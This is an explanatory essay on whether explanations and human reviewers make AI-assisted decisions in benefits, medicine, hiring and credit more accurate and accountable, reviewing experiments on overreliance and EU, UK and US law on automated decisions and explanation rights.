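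The official would normally get little feedback on her decisions. She would hear about a wrong refusal only if the claimant appealed, perhaps months later, and would almost never hear about people she had wrongly paid. Berger and colleagues warn that learning suffers when feedback is late or unreliable. The office could add 20 old claims that staff had thoroughly investigated to her files each week and give her the right answers the same day. This would also let the office estimate what share of the system's mistakes she catches.

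Berger and colleagues describe a broader criticism by Hullman, Kale and Hartline, who think researchers have been too pessimistic about people's use of AI advice. In many experiments, even a perfectly rational participant couldn't have worked out the right answer from the information on the screen. If a participant sees only an applicant's age, debts and an attribution table, accepting the AI's advice may be the most sensible choice. Low catch rates in such experiments reflect the information researchers provided as well as people's abilities. Likewise, if the office gives the official a risk score but no bank statement, her catch rate also reflects what the office gave her.

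### Paying people or making them think

The formula above also suggests that raising the stakes would reduce overreliance. In one of the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid participants more for correct answers, and overreliance fell. This gives some support to the idea that people accept wrong advice partly because they choose not to make the effort to check it.

Holstein and colleagues tested paying people extra for independent work. Their 180 participants had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs, and for each one they could accept the AI's answer or choose their own. They saw the AI's confidence but no explanations. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. Another earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they had worked it out themselves. A third earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 more if they had worked it out themselves, but they could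 earn this bonus only when the AI had low confidence.

Participants without a bonus accepted the AI's answer about 51 per cent of the time. The flat bonus reduced this to 13 per cent and the targeted one to 20 per cent. But the bonuses also made people less likely to accept advice they should have taken. On photographs that the AI identified better than people, acceptance fell from 73 per cent to 30 per cent with the flat bonus and 52 per cent with the targeted one. Neither bonus changed overall accuracy much. It was 64.3 per cent without a bonus, 63.2 per cent with the flat bonus and 65.3 per cent with the targeted one.

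The flat bonus also encouraged participants to choose to answer for themselves and then enter the AI's answer, which earned them the bonus with no extra thought. They did this in about 45 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent in the group without a bonus. A benefits office that rewarded officials for "independent review" could likewise expect them to write a sentence of their own on each file and then sign the recommendation. Paying for every override would be worse, because it would encourage officials to change correct decisions.

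Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which require people to think before they accept an AI's advice. For example, people may have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, or wait before seeing its explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which these measures reduced acceptance of both wrong and right advice. In signal detection terms, at least part of the effect was a stricter criterion for accepting advice, whereas explanations in the used-car experiment loosened the criterion.

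The office may want a stricter criterion if wrongful refusals are especially harmful. The official could record her own view of each proposed refusal, but not of each approval, before the system displayed its reasons. Each refusal would take longer, so she would need fewer files or less time on other work.

She might not like it. Participants in the earlier experiment did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. If the office let its officials try several designs and bought the one they rated most satisfying, it could get the one that led to the worst decisions.

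## What happens when trained professionals oversee AI decisions

Doctors, recruiters and factory inspectors have an advantage over people recruited online to judge used cars or solve mazes, because they know the work and many have spent years learning to notice when something looks wrong. Researchers have tested several groups of professionals, but mostly on simulated cases in which mistakes harmed nobody, so the studies test the effects of expertise better than the effects of high stakes.

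### A biased model with an obvious flaw

In December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in the medical journal JAMA on whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part through an online survey. They reviewed information about patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, considering each condition separately.

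Clinicians assessed two patients without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73 per cent. They assessed another six with a model's predictions, and about half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

Some of the models were biased on purpose. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia.

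| Change in accuracy from the baseline | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, and this difference was not statistically significant. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have.

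Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the flaw obvious and expected clinicians to notice it. Clinicians may have missed it because a heatmap shows which parts of an image a model is using but not what it infers from them. A doctor can't tell from a bright patch over the collarbone that the model is estimating the patient's age. A sentence such as "this model rates most people over 80 as likely to have pneumonia" might have worked better, but the experiment did not include one. In addition, the participants treat patients for a living rather than read X-rays, and the researchers acknowledged that other clinicians might have understood the heatmaps better.

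### Doctors who follow advice with or without reasons

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested 86 intensive-care doctors on treating sepsis. Each doctor viewed 16 patient cases on a screen and prescribed doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, they had no help, saw what other doctors had prescribed, saw an AI system's suggested doses, or saw those doses with a list of the facts that had most influenced them.

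Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with doctors who had no help. Those who also saw the explanation changed it by 85, so the explanation did not make the advice more influential. Because there is no agreed correct dose for such patients, the experiment could not establish whether the doctors were right to change their prescriptions.

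Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice. Some doctors commented that the listed facts did not seem physiologically plausible, which suggests that at least a few were reading them critically.

Even people with medical training can find it hard to resist wrong advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10 per cent disagreed with incorrect AI advice on a skin problem. They also cite a test of a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

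Doctors still seem to consider AI advice under more realistic conditions. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians treated patients in a physical simulation and gave a prescription before seeing the system's advice. After seeing it, they changed the prescription in 105 of 228 trials.

A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found a low risk of bias in only eight of the studies it assessed, about 16 per cent. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions and 88.5 per cent with both predictions and heatmaps. The difference between the last two figures is about seven correct readings out of 875 and was not statistically significant.

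Some experiments that found a benefit cannot show whether explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, the researchers showed participants only correct advice, so someone who accepted all of it would have done perfectly.

### Factory workers and radiologists

The most encouraging results come from two experiments by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. Workers at a Siemens electronics factory looked for defects in 200 pictures of products, and 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All participants saw an AI system's score for each image, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap.

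The first two rows of the table come from the paper. The last, sensitivity (d′), is a rough calculation from them.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs overridden | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Right AI outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

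The heatmaps helped factory workers catch more of the system's mistakes and reject fewer of its correct outputs. The workers were no slower, at about five seconds per picture. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the system alone.

Radiologists with heatmaps also made more correct decisions overall. They caught slightly fewer of the system's mistakes, though that drop may be due to chance. Most of their improvement came from accepting more of the system's correct outputs, as it did for the people who judged used cars.

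The most likely reason for the difference is how easily each group could check the system. Factory workers had a picture of a faultless product, so if the heatmap marked a corner of the circuit board, they could compare that corner with the picture and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist who looks at the area a heatmap marks may still see an ambiguous shadow. This fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people verify an answer, although Senoner and colleagues did not vary how easy the outputs were to verify.

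The radiologists' results also show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a human reviewer is worth keeping. Senoner and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on X-rays with and without lesions. It was 82.2 per cent for the system alone, 79.1 per cent for radiologists without heatmaps and 83.8 per cent for those with them. The errors behind these figures are very different:

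| | Missed, per 100 X-rays with lesions | False alarms, per 100 X-rays without |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 29 | 7 |
| Radiologists without heatmaps | 10 | 32 |
| Radiologists with heatmaps | 10 | 23 |

Radiologists without heatmaps missed about a third as many lesions as the system did, but they raised many more false alarms. That is a reasonable exchange if a missed cancer is far worse than another scan, yet a hospital that compared only balanced accuracy might conclude that these radiologists made the system worse. The heatmaps reduced the false alarms without making radiologists miss more lesions.

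### Recruiters with a better or worse system

Professionals may pay less attention when they know that a system is usually right. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications. None of the recruiters received explanations, so the study tested only human review.

The recruiters had to choose whom to interview based solely on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had advice from a system that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or always, and they knew which kind they had. The main results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period with feedback.

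| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

This experiment is weak evidence that recruiters did worse with the better system, though people often cite it for that. They did do worse on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but the difference was on the border of statistical significance. The share of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily have been chance. The difference in effort is much more convincing. Recruiters with the 75 per cent system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent system.

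Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same data. Recruiters with the better system could have made 85 per cent of decisions correctly by accepting all its advice, but their own changes reduced this to 74 per cent. He thinks the recruiters intervened too much and that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. He also notes that the instructions described the two systems differently. One had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", while the other had performed "very well" and made "a few". These descriptions might therefore have affected the recruiters' effort more than the accuracy figures did.

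Collins's argument is strong for this task, because the recruiters had to infer a mathematics score from a CV and had little information that the system lacked. It applies less well to an official who could phone Dana and find out about the loan. But the effect on effort would still be a problem, because the official would have even less reason to call if the company told her that its system was right 98 per cent of the time.

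### Discrimination that reviewers could see

A human reviewer might prevent discrimination by rejecting biased AI recommendations, or cause it by rejecting fair ones. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined both possibilities in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, for which they recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

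First, 528 other people added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could return borrowed money. These people became the job and loan applicants. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

One group of professionals decided alone. A second group received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. Both systems explained their advice with plus and minus signs beside each of the applicant's characteristics. A professional using the generic system might see two minus signs next to "Female". The researchers had also told these professionals that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

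Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic system, which was discriminatory, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one.

The explanations showed the discrimination, yet the professionals still shifted their decisions towards it. Everyone who had AI advice also had explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations reduced or increased discrimination. The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the advice, because most of them would have earned more by always following either system. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

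EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the first claim well. But no system in the experiment made decisions without a person, so the results don't show whether the professionals reduced the generic system's discrimination. They probably did, since they often ignored its advice. Even when it clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time.

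*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) isolated the effect of explanations more fully, but its participants were online workers rather than professionals. They guessed people's occupations from short biographies with an AI system's help. Explanations that highlighted words associated with gender led participants to override more recommendations that matched gender stereotypes, while those that highlighted words relevant to the job led them to accept more of the system's stereotyped mistakes. Neither type of explanation helped participants tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

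A company could exploit this result. Suppose the benefits system used a claimant's address as a stand-in for nationality. The official would be less likely to object if the explanation included only "deposits exceed declared income". If it included the address, she might reject the recommendation even for a claimant who really was over the limit. Her overrides would then depend on which facts the company chose to display, and only partly on whether the system was right.

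### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) used findings like these to criticize public policy. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that nobody had properly checked the policies' underlying assumption that people can do this. According to Green, the evidence suggests that they cannot.

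He argues that such a policy is worse than ineffective, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. The benefits office could answer every critic by saying that a trained official approves each refusal. Its managers would then have less reason to ask whether the system should recommend refusals at all. When someone discovered a mistake, the managers and the company could blame the official, who would be in the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

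Green proposes moving the main responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and give evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It would then have to make the justification available for public review, and could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The studies of professionals only partly support Green's first claim. The clinicians with the biased models had the patient's history, laboratory results and X-ray, and still became less accurate. But the Siemens workers caught 86 per cent of their system's mistakes even without explanations, and the radiologists found many lesions that their system missed. Some people can oversee some systems well, so an agency would have to find out whether its own staff can oversee the system it uses. None of these experiments tested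 Green's other claim, that a reviewer's presence makes officials and the public more willing to accept a bad system. That claim is about how institutions behave, so experiments with X-rays and job applications cannot settle it.

### What removing the reviewer would change

Defenders of human review can reply that much of this evidence concerns reviewers whose employers or experimenters gave them little chance of succeeding. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also thought their own contribution was judging an applicant's particular situation, which plus and minus signs could not capture. HIIG, a German research institute, likewise calls human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases in its study of lending. Professionals may overestimate their own judgement,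 but an office that gives its official so little time for each claim has not tested how well she could do with more time.

Poor working conditions do not explain every failure. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had far more information about each patient than the official has about Dana, so giving the official more time and better files might not be enough.

Removing the reviewer would deprive claimants of a person who can change a decision before it harms them. Defenders also argue that it would leave nobody to answer for the decision, but this is too strong, because the office would still have to answer to a tribunal. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight to fairness, which it takes to include accountability and empathy as well as freedom from bias. An official could provide accountability and empathy by listening to Dana, but not by signing her refusal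 without speaking to her. The argument therefore supports having officials talk to claimants more than it supports having them sign decisions.

Green's critics can accept his demand for evidence that review works and still believe that a better-designed review would meet it. The larger disagreement is with anyone who uses reviewers' failures to defend the strong form of the substitution claim. Suppose the benefits office tests its official and finds that she catches only 5 of the system's 100 mistakes. A company might cite this as a reason to dismiss her and rely on its explainability scores. Green would see it as a reason to doubt that the office should use the system for refusals at all, since the other 95 people would still receive the wrong decision after she had gone.

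## What the law asks of explanations and of human reviewers

A benefits office in the European Union that dismissed its official and relied on a good explainability score instead would probably be breaking the law. EU law treats explanation and human review as separate safeguards, so an organisation cannot offer an explanation in place of a reviewer. But several laws weaken or remove people's right to an explanation if a human genuinely took part in the decision, so that right can depend on what counts as taking part.

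### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

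Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask whether an organisation made an automated decision about them. If it did, they are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Neither Article 15 nor Article 22 uses the word "explanation". It appears only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's preamble and not binding. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation.

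If the benefits system sent out refusals by itself, Article 22 would plainly apply, and the office would need a law authorising automated refusals. Because an official signs each letter, the office can argue that a person made the decision. If that argument succeeds, Dana loses her claim to information about the system's logic, though she could still ask for her personal data, and the benefit rules might entitle her to reasons for the refusal.

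### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German company SCHUFA, which supplies credit scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, rather than SCHUFA itself, made the decisions.

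Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to court. The German court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. Article 22 applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect the person. The CJEU held that the term "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating a score, and that SCHUFA's scoring was clearly automated. The effect was significant because, according to the German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating that score is therefore already a decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies.

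Any other answer would have left people like OQ with no way to get their scores explained. SCHUFA would not have had to explain them because it would not have counted as making the decision, and the bank could not have done so because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates them.

The ruling does not establish how much reliance is too much. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the CJEU took its description of how banks behave from the German court. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, observes that the CJEU left open when a score stops being decisive and how a company could prove this. Suppose the official in the benefits office reverses 3 of the 340 refusals the system recommends. Her 99 per cent agreement rate looks like "almost all cases", but a careful official with a very accurate system might also reverse only three.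 A court would have to examine how she handled each file as well as how often she agreed.

German courts have since ruled against SCHUFA. *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* (IamExpat) reports that a court in Bamberg found an earlier scoring system unlawful in March 2025, and that a court in Bremen later ruled against automated scores with a negative legal effect on the person scored. Companies may respond by stressing their own role. *Involvierte Logik in Bonitätsprüfung* (2026), a notice about credit checks by the Austrian mobile operator Magenta, states that Magenta makes the final decision independently. This identifies the company responsible, but does not establish that an employee reviews the decision.

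### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on what an explanation must contain began with a mobile phone contract. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts how an operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a woman, CK, that would have cost her €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness too low. The dispute then went through five stages before it reached the CJEU:

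1. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment.
2. The agency challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court. It argued that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.
3. In October 2019, that court ruled for CK. The agency had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, which was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at the score.
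4. The agency added nothing. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the agency had already done enough. The later reference by the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court, dates this refusal to January 2020.
5. CK took the city to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien, which appointed an expert and then, in February 2022, asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

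The expert thought the agency should disclose the personal data it had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The agency should also provide the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

A check made sense because the score the agency had disclosed suggested that CK's credit was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information she had received was false.

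In February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Faithfulness is therefore a legal requirement, although the Court set no test for it. If the agency had calculated one score for CK and another for the operator, it would have to explain the difference.

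The CJEU did not accept the expert's list as a general standard. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is a sufficient explanation, because people could not easily understand them. But a complicated system does not excuse an organisation from explaining which personal data it used and how. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells someone how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

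The table applies this reasoning to four explanations that the benefits office might send Dana if Article 22 covered her case.

| Explanation | Would it probably be enough? |
|---|---|
| "We assess risk with advanced statistical methods." | No, because it does not identify the data the system used |
| The network's full mathematical formula | No, because Dana could not understand it |
| The attribution table with +0.38 for deposits | Doubtful, because it identifies the data but not what the number means |
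| "We counted deposits of €1,600 a month as income. With €1,250, the system would have recommended approval." | Probably, if both statements are true |

The last explanation would also help Dana most, because it would show her that the office had counted the loan as income. The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation mainly so that they can effectively give their point of view on a decision and contest it. They cannot do that properly without understanding the reasons for it. An explanation therefore helps people use human review, and an organisation that offered explanations but no review would defeat the main purpose of explaining.

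The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. CK would not have to take the agency's word that its formula was confidential, though she might not see the formula herself. The authority or court serves as the forum that checks the agency's claim, much as proponents of the institutional view of accountability recommend.

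### What happened after the judgment

The CJEU sent the case back to Vienna more than five years after CK had won there. No published decision since appears to have settled her own request. She would have paid about €640 for the contract between the first court's ruling in her favour and the CJEU's judgment.

The ruling affected other companies more quickly. In March 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about what the judgment required. It warned that the standard was high, that a general description of scoring would probably not meet it, and that an explanation had to address the individual case.

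Austria's highest administrative court has since limited who is entitled to an explanation (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). In April 2021, a man asked a credit agency for the data it held about him. Two years earlier, a mail-order company had looked up his score, and its system could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments if the score was bad. The data protection authority and a lower court both found that the agency owed him an explanation. In June 2026, the highest court overturned the lower court's decision because the possibility of an automated decision was not enough. The lower court had not established that any company had made a particular automated decision about him, or how it had affected him.

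This is a defensible reading of Article 15(1)(h), which refers to automated decisions that fall under Article 22. It is awkward in practice, because people may not know that a score was used against them. An online shop that rejects a customer's score can stop offering her payment by invoice, and she would have to discover that this was a decision about her before she could demand an explanation.

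Credit agencies can't use the restriction to avoid the duty by denying that they make decisions. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that one agency tried this, and that a court ruled that its scoring counted as automated decision-making where other companies relied substantially on the scores. Since the June 2026 ruling, though, claimants have to prove that reliance in their own cases.

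### How the EU's AI Act divides the work

The AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, and many used in credit and hiring. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. In the running example, the company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer.

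| Article | Who must act | Main duty | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and give them instructions | The company states how accurate the system is and where it tends to fail |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | The official can see and reject each recommendation |
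| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The office trains the official and lets her overrule the system |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Dana learns how the recommendation contributed to her refusal |

Articles 13 and 14 treat explanation as a means to oversight. The provider must supply information so that someone at the deployer can notice a problem and act. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 86 creates a separate duty to the person affected, which the office would not fulfil by giving the official a better interface.

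Article 86 would help Dana where the GDPR might not, because it covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even when an official signs them. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it does not require anyone to reconsider the decision, so Dana would still have to appeal under the benefit rules.

The office's duties under Article 26 could matter more. An official with 2 minutes and 24 seconds per file may have the training and authority the article requires but not the "necessary support". The Act sets no minimum review time and no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so a regulator would have to argue that the office gave her too little time to catch many errors.

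These duties do not yet apply to most of the systems discussed here. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Omnibus, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties on providers and deployers, so lawyers may argue about whether the delay applies to it too. Until the duties start, people in Dana's position depend mainly on the GDPR and national law.

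### What counts as human involvement

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token sign-off does not count as human involvement for Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Two newer laws, in California and the United Kingdom, adopt this idea in different ways.

California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that use it for significant decisions, such as lending, housing and hiring, have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. A business escapes those rules if a person is involved who meets three conditions:

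- The person knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision.
- They review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is much less specific. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not list what the human involved must know or do, but ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count.

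California's rules apply to businesses, not government offices, but a private housing lender might employ someone in the same position as Dana's official. That employee would probably fail California's second condition if she signed recommendations without opening the bank statements. Her employer would have more room under the UK Act to argue that reading the recommendation and signing the letter was meaningful, though that argument looks weak because the system's profiling would have produced nearly the whole decision.

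The consequences of passing the test for human involvement differ less between California and the UK. In California, consumers can normally opt out of a significant automated decision and ask about the logic behind it, but they lose both rights if a person was sufficiently involved. A business can also refuse opt-outs if it allows people to appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. In the UK, an organisation that makes a solely automated decision must tell the person about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act now allows most such decisions if these safeguards exist, but keeps tighter limits on those based on sensitive data such as health records.

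Under both laws, therefore, an organisation that has a human reviewer owes less to the person affected. That is reasonable if the reviewer catches mistakes, but neither law requires evidence that she does. An official could know how the system works, read every file and have full authority, and still accept all 100 wrong recommendations. The clinicians who followed a biased model in Jabbour's experiment would probably have met all of California's conditions.

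### A judge without an explanation

American law has examples of both explanation without human review and human review without explanation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to use a risk score that nobody could explain to the defendant. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including attempting to flee a traffic officer. The trial judge sentenced him to six years in prison and, in doing so, mentioned that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, had rated him as high-risk.

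Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, noting that he could check the public records and questionnaire answers on which the score was based, and that the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. But the court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They cannot use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and the report that contains the score must carry written warnings, including one that the company's secrecy prevents disclosure of how it calculates scores.

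The court thus relied on the human judge in place of an explanation, assuming that someone who knew a score's limitations could give it suitable weight. This assumption is doubtful, given that the European recruiters and bankers described earlier shifted their decisions towards discriminatory advice even after researchers had warned them about it. An appeal court also has difficulty telling how much a score influenced a sentence, because it has only the judge's own account.

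The CJEU's approach to secrecy would probably have helped Loomis more than the Wisconsin court's did. In CK's case, the agency had to give the allegedly secret information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much CK could see. The Wisconsin court ruled without seeing how COMPAS weighted Loomis's answers.

### Reasons without a reviewer

American lenders, by contrast, must give reasons to applicants they refuse, but they need not have a person review the refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the reasons to be specific and to include the main ones. A lender cannot merely say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. Lenders generally list up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with credit limits.

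The duty to give specific reasons applies whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by adding a human signature. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that lenders cannot use an algorithm's complexity to excuse vague reasons. Such guidance interprets the rule and is easier to revoke than the rule itself, but revoking it would not end the duty.

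An applicant who learns that her card balances were too high can pay some of them off before applying again. If the balances are wrong, she can dispute her credit report under a different law. But if she has a good reason for them, such as a hospital bill her insurer is about to pay, the Act does not require the lender to listen. Dana would have learned about her deposits from the same kind of notice, but she would still have had no one to tell about her brother.

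Colorado tried to combine explanations with human review. Its 2024 AI Act required organisations that used AI in an important adverse decision to state their reasons, how far AI had contributed, and what data it used. People could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Businesses objected to the cost and the vague wording, and legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that it violates the constitutional right to free speech. Lenders have therefore had to plan around uncertain rules in Colorado, while their duty to give reasons under federal law has stayed the same.

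### Whether people get decisions changed

A case against the Austrian credit agency KSV1870 shows that a challenge can succeed but still come too late. A man applied online for electricity from Unsere Wasserkraft, a supplier that used KSV1870's scores. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the supplier confirmed his application and then rejected it within about a minute. The regulator later found that no human had taken part in the decision.

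He investigated and found that KSV1870 had given him a wrong score, according to heise online's *Schufa ruling sets a precedent*. The agency then raised the score. He could have had the contract with the new score, but *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870*, by the Vienna privacy organisation noyb, reports that he had already gone to another supplier. noyb helped him bring a complaint.

In September 2025, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that KSV1870 had violated Article 22 by calculating and passing on the score, and had failed to give him information that Articles 14 and 15 required. The authority ordered that he receive full information within four weeks, but refused his request for a ban against the electricity supplier. According to noyb (2025), KSV1870 may not score him in this way again without his consent, and both companies must explain their decisions.

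Together with the court cases above, this gives a small and rather discouraging set of results:

| Person | What they won | What happened to the original decision |
|---|---|---|
| OQ, refused a loan | A ruling that a score can itself be a decision | Still refused, as far as the judgment records, although SCHUFA told the CJEU it had erased the disputed score |
| CK, refused a phone contract | A right to an explanation of the actual procedure | Still refused, as far as the judgment records |
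| Applicant for electricity | A finding that the scoring was unlawful, and an order for information | The score improved after he had found another supplier |
| Man with a mail-order score | Nothing so far, after five years | The lower court had not identified a particular refusal |

In the electricity case, the applicant discovered the mistake through his own research, and the score changed before the authority ordered an explanation. The case is therefore weak evidence that a right to explanation gets decisions corrected. His experience and CK's five years in court over a phone contract fit Edwards and Veale's warning that people often lack the time, money and expertise to use information rights.

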